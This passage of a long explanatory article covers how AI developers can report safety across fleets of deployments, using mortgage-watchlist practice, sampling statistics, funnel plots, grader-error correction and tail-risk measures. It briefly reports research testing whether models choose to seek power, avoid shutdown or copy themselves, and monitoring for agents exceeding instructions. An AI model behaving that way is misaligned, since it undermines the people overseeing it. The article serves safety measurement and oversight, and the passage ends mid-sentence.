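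Outlier rules also get weaker as failures become more common. A usual test is whether a score is more than three standard deviations below the mean (the standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are). Among the 40 assistants, the mean is 98.55 and the standard deviation is 2.85, so the four weak ones are exactly three standard deviations below the mean and just escape. If eight assistants scored 90%, the mean would be 97.6 and the standard deviation 3.8, and each weak assistant would be only two standard deviations below. In a fleet with just two different scores, where a fraction p of the deployments has the lower one, the distance is:

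√((1 − p) ÷ p)

This formula doesn't include the lower score, so the four assistants would be three standard deviations below the mean even if they scored zero. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 10% of the deployments in any fleet can be three or more standard deviations below the mean, however many are failing.

None of CREFC's coverage triggers depends on how a loan compares with the rest of its pool. The servicer makes comparisons afterwards, when explaining a low ratio. For an apartment building, for instance, the servicer should comment on how the rents compare with those of competitors. A developer could likewise set the failing line by how much harm is tolerable, and investigate any deployment whose score has fallen or is an outlier.

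### The watch line

A deployment that has just crossed the failing line may have been getting worse for months. A watch line, which a deployment reaches before the failing line, gives the developer time to find out why, as the credit thresholds of 1.10 and 1.20 do for loans that can still cover their payments. Crossing the watch line should lead only to a review, so that false alarms do little harm and customers have little reason to hide a bad month. Deployments between the two lines do not count toward the tail figures.

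The gap between the lines is easier to judge in unsafe rates than in scores. A watch line of 99.5% and a failing line of 98% correspond to unsafe rates of 0.5% and 2%, so the unsafe rate of a deployment that has just reached the watch line can quadruple before it fails, even though the two scores look close. Engineers often build in a safety factor of this kind, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests something similar for extrapolating from test results to real use.

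The record shows whether the gap between the watch line and the failing line is right. If deployments regularly fail without first being on watch, the watch line is too low or the reviews are too far apart. If half the fleet is always on watch, reviewers will probably stop taking the watch status seriously.

### A separate line for severe harm

A deployment can have a better safety score than another and still be far more dangerous. For example, a deployment that gives 100 rude or unhelpful replies that reviewers mark as unsafe in 10,000 interactions scores 99%. One that gives ten such replies and ten that could kill someone, in the same number of interactions, scores 99.8%.

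Giving severe failures a larger weight only partly solves this. If one severe failure counts as ten mild ones, the totals are 100 and 110. The second deployment could then have a lower total than the first by eliminating its ten rude replies and only one of its ten deadly ones. Whatever the weight, eliminating enough rude replies can offset a deadly one. A separate line for severe harm prevents this.

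Under a rule of this sort, mortgage servicers put a loan on the watchlist whenever they learn of a threat to life or safety at the building, regardless of the loan's coverage ratio. CREFC gives the example of a 65-unit apartment complex in Porterville, California. An inspector found it in normal condition for its age, except that wood rot was causing one unit's balcony to fall. That defect alone put the loan on the watchlist, and the servicer expected invoices and photographs as proof of repair.

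CREFC's other example for this rule is mould on the ceiling of one shower. If a developer defines severe harm that loosely, its list will fill up with minor problems and readers will have trouble finding the serious ones.

For agents, one basis for the definition is whether anyone can undo the action. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which deals with insuring agents, grades actions from 0 to 1:

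| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0.00 |
| Adding to a database that can be rolled back | 0.20 |
| Deleting something that can be restored | 0.70 |
| Sending an email or other external message | 0.80 |
| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Permanently deleting data | 1.00 |

The paper advises changing these values where backups or approval steps make an action easier to reverse. A developer might treat any action with a value of 0.80 or higher as potentially severe. Such actions are rare. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample, or about 8,000 of nearly a million, were irreversible. Errors in these actions would therefore have very little effect on an error rate calculated over all actions.

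Reversibility alone is not enough to classify failures, because an assistant that recommends a fatal dose has only produced text. Advice should be classified by what happens if someone follows it. Wind and colleagues used two classes, high-risk errors and a stricter group of answers that directly support an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. Multi-step retrieval produced more high-risk errors than single-step retrieval but fewer answers in the stricter group, 1.6% compared with 1.9%. Both differences are small, fewer than two questions in 200, but the choice of class can decide which method looks safer.

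### Deployments that nobody can score

Some customers do not let the developer keep their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that, under zero data retention, the company does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request and runs its automated checks on each interaction separately. Reviewers then have no conversations to sample. OpenAI is testing a system that detects patterns across interactions, but OpenAI staff would see only the category and severity of an alert.

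Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5, then developed an alternative for customers who could not accept it. The alternative opened as a public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Customers store the conversations themselves, and automated monitoring sends them reports of suspicious patterns without the prompts or responses. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring. The monitoring looks for serious misuse and for agents that exceed their instructions, so a deployment with no alerts could still give a lot of bad medical advice.

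These deployments may not be average. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes that retention was a particular difficulty for regulated industries, and the customers Anthropic consulted included banks, law firms and healthcare companies. There is no reason to expect their deployments to resemble a shopping assistant. They may be more careful than most, or their mistakes may do more damage.

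Leaving them out is no better. If the tutoring company in the first invented fleet stopped sharing its data, the measured average would rise from 99.11% to 99.59%, exactly as if the homework helper had closed, while pupils went on using it. Each group therefore needs its own row:

| Group | Deployments | Share of hosted traffic | Average score | Below failing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 140 | 70% | 99.4% | 3 deployments, 2% of hosted traffic |
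| Data not retained | 60 | 30% | Not measured | Unknown |
| Downloaded models | Unknown | Outside the total | Not measured | Unknown |

The developer bills the 60 customers, so it knows how much they use the system. A reader can work out from this table that failing deployments account for between 2% and 32% of hosted traffic. The range is wide but accurate, and it gives the developer a reason to ask customers for scores from their own reviewers. Those scores should be labeled separately because, as Lin and colleagues observe, whoever operates a system often has both the best data on it and an interest in the result.

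Downloaded models are harder to weight, because the developer may not know who runs them. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) estimates how widely different models are used from software installs, model downloads and academic citations. Leaving out any one signal moved no model by more than three places in the ranking. A stable ranking doesn't give the number of users, though, since one download may serve a million people or none. When the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate and reporting that as a finding. Downloaded models may well become more common, as *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes more companies turning to open models to keep control of their data.

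A developer can also overlook a group entirely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Some safeguards did not run there for eleven months, and the setting that disabled them also disabled the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its risk rating for that period from very low to low. It reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. A developer is more likely to find such a group by listing its deployments from billing records, access keys and internal tools than by starting from its safety logs, which in this case had no record of the flagged traffic.

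## Counting failing deployments from small samples

A loan's coverage ratio comes from accounts that are meant to include all of the building's rent and costs, whereas a safety score usually comes from a small sample of conversations, because nobody has time to read them all. With a small sample, some good deployments will score below the failing line by chance, and some bad ones will score above it.

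### What the raw count gets wrong

Suppose a developer has 1,000 deployments, of which 980 are truly 99% safe and 20 are truly 95% safe. A deployment fails if it is less than 97% safe. Reviewers read 50 randomly chosen interactions from each deployment. A deployment with one unsafe interaction in its sample scores 98% and passes, while one with two unsafe interactions scores 96% and fails.

If each interaction has a probability p of being unsafe, the binomial formula gives the chance of finding exactly k unsafe interactions in n reviews:

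P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k interactions out of n. For a good deployment, p is 0.01:

- P(0) = 0.99^50 = 0.605
- P(1) = 50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49 = 0.306
- P(2 or more) = 1 − 0.605 − 0.306 = 0.089

About 88 of the 980 good deployments therefore fall below the line. For a bad deployment, the chance of two or more is 0.721, so about 14 of the 20 bad deployments fall below it too. The developer would report 102 failing deployments when there are 20, and six out of seven of those reported would be good. Even if all 1,000 deployments were good, it would still report about 89.

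With 200 reviews each, a deployment needs seven unsafe interactions to score below 97%:

| | 50 reviews each | 200 reviews each |
|---|---|---|
| Good deployments below the line | 88 of 980 | 4 of 980 |
| Bad deployments below the line | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Failing deployments reported | 102 | 22 |
| Total reviews | 50,000 | 200,000 |

The total of 22 is close to the true number partly because the false flags offset the missed failures. It would be higher if a score of exactly 97% counted as failing, because the list would then include about 16 good deployments instead of four.

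### Confidence limits and the rule of three

A confidence interval shows how much a score could be off by chance. For a deployment with two unsafe interactions in 50, the 95% interval for the true score runs from 86.3% to 99.5%, so the deployment could easily be good or bad.

The developer could count a deployment as failing only if its whole interval is below 97%, which takes at least five unsafe interactions in 50. This rule flags almost none of the good deployments, but only two of the 20 bad ones. No deployment can clearly pass either, because even 50 safe interactions out of 50 are consistent with a true score of about 94%.

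That last figure comes from the rule of three. If the true unsafe rate is p, the chance of seeing no unsafe interactions in n reviews is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3 ÷ n. If reviewers find no unsafe interactions in 300 reviews, the upper 95% confidence limit on the deployment's unsafe rate is therefore about 1%. To show that a deployment is above a 97% line, reviewers need about 100 interactions with none unsafe. For the hospital's medication assistant, whose line was 99.79%, they need more than 1,400.

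The rule is common in medicine. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect drug companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in trials, even though it can make these side effects look more common than they are. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99%, the limit is about 4.6 ÷ n, or 1.5% after 300 clean reviews.

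*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every unsafe interaction they read.

### A second sample

Reviewers can read 50 interactions from every deployment instead of 200, then read 200 new ones from each of the 102 deployments that scored below the line. This takes about 70,000 reviews. About 13 deployments fail the second time, and almost all of them are truly bad. But reviewers miss seven bad deployments, most of them because they passed the first round.

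A stricter test in the first round catches more of the bad deployments. With a watch line of 99.5%, a single unsafe interaction in 50 sends a deployment to the second round. About 405 deployments reach the second round, which raises the total to about 131,000 reviews. The developer then finds 16 of the 20 bad deployments and wrongly flags about two good ones.

The developer should judge the second sample without adding in the first. Good deployments that fail the first round had unlucky samples. They average 95.7% in that round and about 99% in the next, though nothing about them has changed. Adding the samples together would count the unlucky results against them again. If the developer compared the two rounds, it could announce that most of its failing deployments had recovered when it had repaired none of them.

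### Funnel plots

Deployments rarely have equal numbers of reviews, and a score of 96% means much more after 1,000 reviews than after 50. Hospital auditors deal with this by drawing a funnel plot. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, explain the method using heart surgery and other heart procedures in England and Wales. Each hospital is a point, with its number of procedures on the horizontal axis and its death rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the average or some other target, and curved limits on either side get closer to it as the number of procedures grows:

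limits = p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the target rate and n the number of procedures. Auditors commonly use z = 1.96 for an "alert", which 5% of ordinary hospitals should trigger by chance, and z = 3.09 for an "alarm", which 0.2% should trigger. Half of these would be unusually good results. For the fleet of 1,000, with an average score of 98.92%, the lower limits are:

| Reviews | Alert below | Alarm below |
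|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 200 | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| 1,000 | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | 98.7% | 98.6% |

The formula treats scores as if they could take any value, but unsafe interactions come in whole numbers. With 50 reviews, three unsafe interactions trigger an alarm, and about 14 of the 980 good deployments will have that many, while the nominal rate would lead the developer to expect one. Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, found the same problem with death counts, where the true chance of a false alarm can be quite different from the nominal one.

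With large samples, too many hospitals fall outside the limits when their true rates differ, because the limits assume that all hospitals have the same rate. In the table, a deployment that scores 98.5% on 10,000 reviews triggers an alarm, although it is well above the failing line. Auditors can widen the limits to allow for ordinary differences between hospitals. Pavlou and colleagues found that without this correction the basic method flagged several more hospitals. Even with it, the three methods they compared did not fully agree. Between them, the methods flagged three of 41 hospitals in one dataset, but only one was flagged by all three. In the other dataset they flagged seven of 88, and all three agreed on two.

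Like any outlier rule, widening the funnel's limits can hide failures, because the failures themselves add to the spread. A developer can instead centre the funnel on the score below which a deployment counts as failing. Deployments below the funnel are then clearly failing, those above it are clearly passing, and those inside it need more reviews.

### Shrinking scores towards the average

A deployment that scores 94% on 50 reviews is more likely to be a good deployment with an unlucky sample than a bad deployment, because good deployments outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. Statisticians can account for this by moving the score towards the fleet average, a method called shrinkage.

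For safety scores, the usual model is the beta-binomial. It assumes that the deployments' true unsafe rates follow a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The count in each sample then follows the binomial formula. After k unsafe interactions in n reviews, the estimated unsafe rate is:

(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

In effect, the model gives every deployment a + b extra interactions, of which a are unsafe.

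The developer estimates a and b from the whole fleet. The average unsafe rate is 1.08%. With 50 reviews per deployment, the raw scores have a standard deviation of 1.56 points, but chance alone would produce 1.46. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.56 points for the true rates. A beta distribution with that average and standard deviation has a = 3.67 and b = 336.

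For a deployment with three unsafe interactions in 50:

(3.67 + 3) ÷ (3.67 + 336 + 50) = 1.71%

The deployment's score moves from 94% to 98.3%. If the same 94% came from 12 unsafe interactions in 200 reviews, the score would move only to 97.1%, because the deployment's own record would get more weight.

These are better estimates for single deployments, but the developer can't use them to count failures. A deployment would need at least nine unsafe interactions in 50 for its shrunken score to fall below 97%, so the developer would almost certainly report no failing deployments. With 200 reviews per deployment, it would report about four failing deployments.

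Miratrix's *Plotting distributions of site-level impact estimates* shows the cause with a simulated education experiment at 100 sites. The program's true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.2. The raw estimates were too spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.34, and the shrunken estimates were too close together, at 0.13. When ten sites have similar high estimates, a few of them probably have large effects, but nobody knows which, so the method shrinks all ten toward the average. In the fleet, about 16 deployments have three unsafe interactions in 50. About four of them are truly bad, but all 16 get a shrunken score of 98.3%.

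### Estimating the number of extremes

Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, distinguish three aims: a good estimate for each unit, a good ranking, and a good picture of how the values are spread. They show that no single set of estimates can be best at all three, and propose a compromise:

1. For each possible score, work out the probability that each deployment's true score is below it, and average these probabilities across the fleet. This gives an estimated distribution of true scores.
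2. Take 1,000 evenly spaced values from that distribution, one for each deployment.
3. Rank the deployments by their expected position.
4. Give the lowest value to the lowest-ranked deployment, the next lowest to the next, and so on.

An older method, constrained Bayes, stretches the shrunken scores until their spread matches the estimated true spread. In Miratrix's simulation, this raised the scores' standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.21. Lockwood's *triple_goal* function for the statistical software R calculates both kinds of estimate.

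*The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026) compared the methods in 702 simulated settings. Ordinary shrinkage gave the most accurate estimates for individual sites in all 702. Constrained Bayes estimated the distribution of effects better than ordinary shrinkage in 694 settings, and the triple-goal method did so in 688.

In the invented fleet, though, both methods put only about six deployments below the line, when the true number is 20. The beta curve has a single hump, so it can't represent a small separate group at 95%. Miratrix ran into the same problem when most of the true effects were small and a few were large, and every method he tried failed badly. *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009) also warns that triple-goal estimates are sensitive to the distribution the analyst assumes.

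A model with two groups, one at 99% and one at 95%, does recover the right number. It gives each deployment a probability of being bad:

| Unsafe in 50 reviews | Deployments, approximately | Shrunken score (beta model) | Probability of being bad (two-group model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 594 | 99.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 303 | 98.8% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 79 | 98.5% | 7% |
| 3 | 16 | 98.3% | 27% |
| 4 | 4 | 98.0% | 66% |
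| 5 or more | 2 | 97.8% or less | 94% |

Adding up every deployment's probability of failing gives 20. This works because we invented the fleet and know it has two groups. A real developer would have to guess the shape of the distribution, and more reviews are the best protection against guessing wrong.

Publishing probabilities is still better than publishing a yes-or-no flag. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100 centers of Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people. It reports each center's probabilities of belonging in the lower, middle and upper tiers, to inform decisions about contracts and oversight. A customer told that their deployment had a 27% chance of failing would know to ask for more reviews.

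### Errors by an automated grader

Developers often have a language model grade the conversations, which makes large samples affordable. But the grader makes mistakes of its own, and extra reviews don't remove them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the effect. In terms of safety scores:

reported score = true score × s + (1 − true score) × (1 − u)

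Suppose the grader marks 99% of safe interactions as safe (s) and 80% of unsafe interactions as unsafe (u). A truly 99% safe deployment then scores 98.2% on average, and a truly 95% safe one scores 95.05%. The bad deployments' scores barely change because the grader's misses and false alarms nearly cancel, but the good deployments look almost twice as unsafe as they are. With 50 interactions from each deployment, the number of good deployments below the line rises from 88 to about 221, and the developer would report about 235 failures.

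If the developer knows s and u, it can reverse the formula:

true score = (reported score + u − 1) ÷ (s + u − 1)

For the good deployment, this gives (0.9821 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.79 = 0.99. The developer has to estimate both rates by having people label some of the same interactions, and small errors in s matter a lot when scores are high. If the developer believed s was 99.5%, the corrected score would be 98.4%. Estimating s to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 interactions that people have judged safe. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a less accurate grader, about 200 labelled answers gave an interval ten points wide, too wide to separate 99% from 95%.

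*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because its denominator is then close to zero. Reusing one set of error rates also assumes that they are the same in every deployment. A grader that detects a rude reply to a bank customer may miss a wrong dose, so a single correction for the whole fleet could make some scores less accurate.

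Sometimes no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The assistant's automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. The rule of three, applied to the gate's result, would have put the share of defective conversations at no more than about 3%. With u at zero and s at 100%, the correction's denominator is zero, so the formula has no answer.

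The gate's count of zero came mostly from a fault in how the company had connected its software. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model grading them noted a suspected bug in 125. The model could score only three things: whether the assistant understood the request, whether it kept to the brand's voice, and whether it personalised the reply. It filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or cart contents under brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores and failed a conversation only if the software crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues also found that graders do worst on defects that span several messages, such as when a customer mentions a dairy allergy after ordering and then confirms the order anyway.

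### Failures too rare for any sample

Reviewers would need to check about three million interactions and find no dangerous ones to rule out a rate of dangerous interactions above one in a million. At that rate, a deployment with ten million interactions would have about ten dangerous ones.

Developers can get more from a small test by measuring probabilities. A language model's answers are partly random, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of queries:

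1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, and keep the ten highest.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare each one is, such as 1 in 1,000 for the highest of 1,000 queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

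Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes of test, 72% were. The method gave too low a figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

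| Forecast | Ten highest probabilities | Curve through all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. But most of these larger errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

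Another of their experiments resembles the problem of a fleet. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and tested whether each prompt made the model choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a bad choice among as many as 90,000, with an average error of 0.05. When no prompt in the small sample made a bad choice more likely than not, the error was 0.14. A developer could use the same approach to estimate how badly the worst of its untested deployments might behave, but not to identify that deployment.

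The models picked multiple-choice answers to invented scenarios, and a model may act differently when it has real tools. The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble the test queries, which fails if attackers adapt or customers find new uses. No experiment went beyond 1,000 times the size of the test. Ten unusual values can also distort the line.

Measuring these probabilities takes many samples when they are small. If a model gives one harmful answer in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers will contain none 95% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address this with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered version. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the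 altered model's. If 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful and each is 2,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.20 ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000.

This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also showed how much a single answer per question can miss. They put 313 harmful questions to five small models, first taking each model's single most likely answer and then sampling 10,000 answers per question:

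| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a question is worded. It often changed by several powers of ten when another model rephrased the questions without adding tricks. For one question, Phi-4's rate went from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers. However, estimates from 30% of the rephrased questions predicted the worst rates among the other 70% fairly well.

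The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own model, but a hospital that buys the system usually can't. Angell and colleagues tested it only on short sets of questions, with single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The method also relies on an automated grader. If the grader wrongly marks one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful, a true rate of one in 10,000 will look about 11 times as high.

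## Setting out the report and acting on it

Suppose a developer has 200 deployments that together handle 10 million interactions a month and, to keep the sums simple, that every safety score is exact. In 190 of them, which handle 9.8 million interactions, 99.6% are safe. Another seven handle 150,000 interactions between them and score 96%, and the last three handle 50,000 and score 80%. The failing line is 97% and the watch line is 99%.

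(9.8 × 99.6 + 0.15 × 96 + 0.05 × 80) ÷ 10 = 99.448

The developer would publish 99.4%, the same figure that the hospital administrator heard. A table by score band gives the administrator the rest:

| Safety score | Deployments | Interactions | Share of interactions | Average score | Unsafe interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 190 | 9,800,000 | 98% | 99.6% | 39,200 |
| 97% to just under 99% | 0 | 0 | 0% | None | 0 |
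| *Failing line: 97%* | | | | | |
| 90% to just under 97% | 7 | 150,000 | 1.5% | 96.0% | 6,000 |
| Under 90% | 3 | 50,000 | 0.5% | 80.0% | 10,000 |
| Whole fleet | 200 | 10,000,000 | 100% | 99.4% | 55,200 |

Ten deployments (5% of the fleet) fail. They handle 2% of the fleet's interactions but produce 29% of the unsafe ones (16,000 of 55,200).

One band edge has to fall exactly on the failing line. If the developer had used a band from 95% to 99%, the seven deployments at 96% would share a row with any in that band that passed. Computershare's lowest coverage band has this fault. The table should also include the empty row, so that readers can see that no deployment is close to failing and next month's table has the same rows. Severe failures go on a separate line below the table.

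Closing the worst three deployments would remove 10,000 unsafe interactions, 18% of the fleet's total, but would raise the average by only 0.1 points, from 99.45% to 99.55%. Raising the 190 good deployments from 99.6% to 99.7% would prevent 9,800 and have almost the same effect on the average. The two changes would affect users very differently, because someone who uses one of the worst three gets an unsafe answer one time in five, compared with one in 250 in the good deployments. However, a developer that worked only on its failing deployments would not reduce the 71% of unsafe interactions that happen in deployments that pass.

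### Five tail figures

No single number describes the failing deployments fully. Each of these can stay the same while something important changes:

| Tail figure | In this fleet | A change that would leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failing deployments | 10 | The worst three fall from 80% to 40% |
| Their share of exposure | 2% | The same traffic moves from ten failing deployments to 100 |
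| Their average depth below the line | 5 points | Twice as much traffic fails by the same average amount |
| Expected shortfall, worst 2% of exposure | 92% | All ten score 92%, so none is as bad as 80% |
| Worst single score | 80% | Fifty more deployments fall to 80% |

The depth figure can improve when the fleet gets worse. Suppose ten typical good deployments, with about 516,000 interactions between them, drop to 96.9%. Twice as many deployments now fail, but the new failures are only 0.1 points below the line, so the average depth shrinks from 5 points to about 1.5. The developer can avoid this by also reporting the total excess, the number of unsafe interactions beyond what the failing line allows. In this example, the total rises from 10,000 to about 10,500.

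Expected shortfall is the average score within the worst stated share of exposure. To calculate it for the worst 2%:

1. Sort the deployments from the lowest score to the highest.
2. Go down the list until they add up to 2% of interactions, here 200,000. If the last deployment goes over, count only part of it.
3. Average their scores, weighted by interactions: (50,000 × 80 + 150,000 × 96) ÷ 200,000 = 92.

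The figure for the worst 2% of exposure combines how many people a failure reaches with how bad the failure is, and it doesn't depend on where the developer sets the threshold for failing. It changes with the share of exposure covered, from 88% for the worst 1% to 96.6% for the worst 5%, so the developer should choose the share before seeing the scores. Every fleet has a worst 2%, even one in which nothing fails, so readers can't treat the figure as a count of failures.

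### Tail measures for language models

Two papers from 2026 use measures like these on language models. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, put 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects to eleven models. Three language models acted as judges and scored each answer from 0 to 1 on bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, with higher scores for more harm. The paper combines the four scores into one:

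risk = −log[(1 − bias) × (1 − fairness) × (1 − ethics) × (1 − reliability)]

An answer that scores 0.5 on all four has a risk of 2.77. The logarithm spreads out the worst answers, which would otherwise all bunch together just below 1. Abhishek and colleagues then report each model's mean risk and its expected shortfall, the average over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45 of them). Six of the eleven models:

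| Model | Mean risk | Average risk, worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

The results for the eleven models don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail. The pair that comes closest is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose means are nearly equal and whose tails differ by 8%. They are also the only pair that changes places when the models are ranked by tail instead of mean. Abhishek and colleagues propose ruling out any model whose tail risk is above a set tolerance. A tolerance of 4 would admit five of the eleven models, and a limit of 0.6 on the mean would admit the same five.

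The method has other weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the lowest risk, was also one of the three judges, though the judges did not know which model had written an answer. A model can also get a low risk score by refusing to answer.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026), the second paper, builds a tail limit into training. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a new task, and this can weaken its safety. Entesari and Fazlyab first prove that limiting the average loss of safety can still allow many large losses, much as a high fleet average can still allow failing deployments.

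Their method therefore limits the share of bad cases directly, aiming to let no more than 5% of the safety examples get worse by more than a set amount. At each training step, it checks whether the planned change would break an approximate version of this limit and, if so, makes the smallest correction needed to stay within it.

To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models on tasks in which half the training examples were harmful. They then put 700 harmful prompts to each model, and a classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful. The results for the model Qwen-3.5-4B, on a task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, were:

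| Version | Answers counted as harmful | 90th percentile of harm probability | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 0.707 | 91.5% |
| After safety training | 35.0% | 0.738 | 94.0% |
| Then ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 0.890 | 97.3% |
| Or fine-tuning with the tail limit | 34.0% | 0.726 | 95.7% |

The 90th percentile is the level that one answer in ten exceeds. The tail limit kept both harm figures close to their levels after safety training, with a small loss of accuracy. It did less well on the larger Qwen-3.5-9B, where two rival methods produced slightly fewer harmful answers on the same task (52.9% and 53.1%, compared with 53.9% for the tail limit) and had lower 90th percentiles.

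In the first two rows, safety training reduced the share of harmful answers by eight points, while the 90th percentile rose slightly. A developer that published only one of these figures would report either an improvement or a decline, depending on which it chose.

Both papers measure across prompts, not deployments, so neither method could show whether the worst 5% of prompts all come from one clinic's patients or are spread thinly over every customer. A developer can apply the same arithmetic to a fleet by replacing each prompt with a deployment and weighting it by exposure, but the papers' results do not carry over.

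### A watchlist with deadlines

The table shows how many deployments fail. In the watchlist, the developer writes down what it is doing about each one. The rules for entry and release could look like this:

| Reason for entry | Class | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 97% | Serious | Three months in a row at 99% or more, counting only interactions since the repair |
| Score from 97% to just under 99% | Review | One month at 99% or more |
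| Unsafe rate at least double the rate at approval | Review | One month below double |
| Any severe failure | Serious | The repair works on the original case and on similar ones |
| No usable scores for a month | Review, then serious after three months | A full month of scores |
| Third entry within a year | Serious | Six months without another |

Several of these follow the credit watchlist. CREFC has servicers keep a loan on the list for three months after it returns from the special servicer, and during that time they ignore warning signs from before its return. A loan also goes on the list if the borrower pays late three times in twelve months, even if every payment eventually arrives. The scores used to release a deployment need to come from enough reviews to show whether it was repaired or scored well by chance.

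Each entry needs a written cause that is specific enough to check. One of CREFC's examples concerns a building whose occupancy fell from 89% to 67% in three months, because a tenant with 22% of the space left when its lease ended. The departure accounts for the entire fall. "The model made errors" would not pass this test. An entry for one of the three worst deployments might read:

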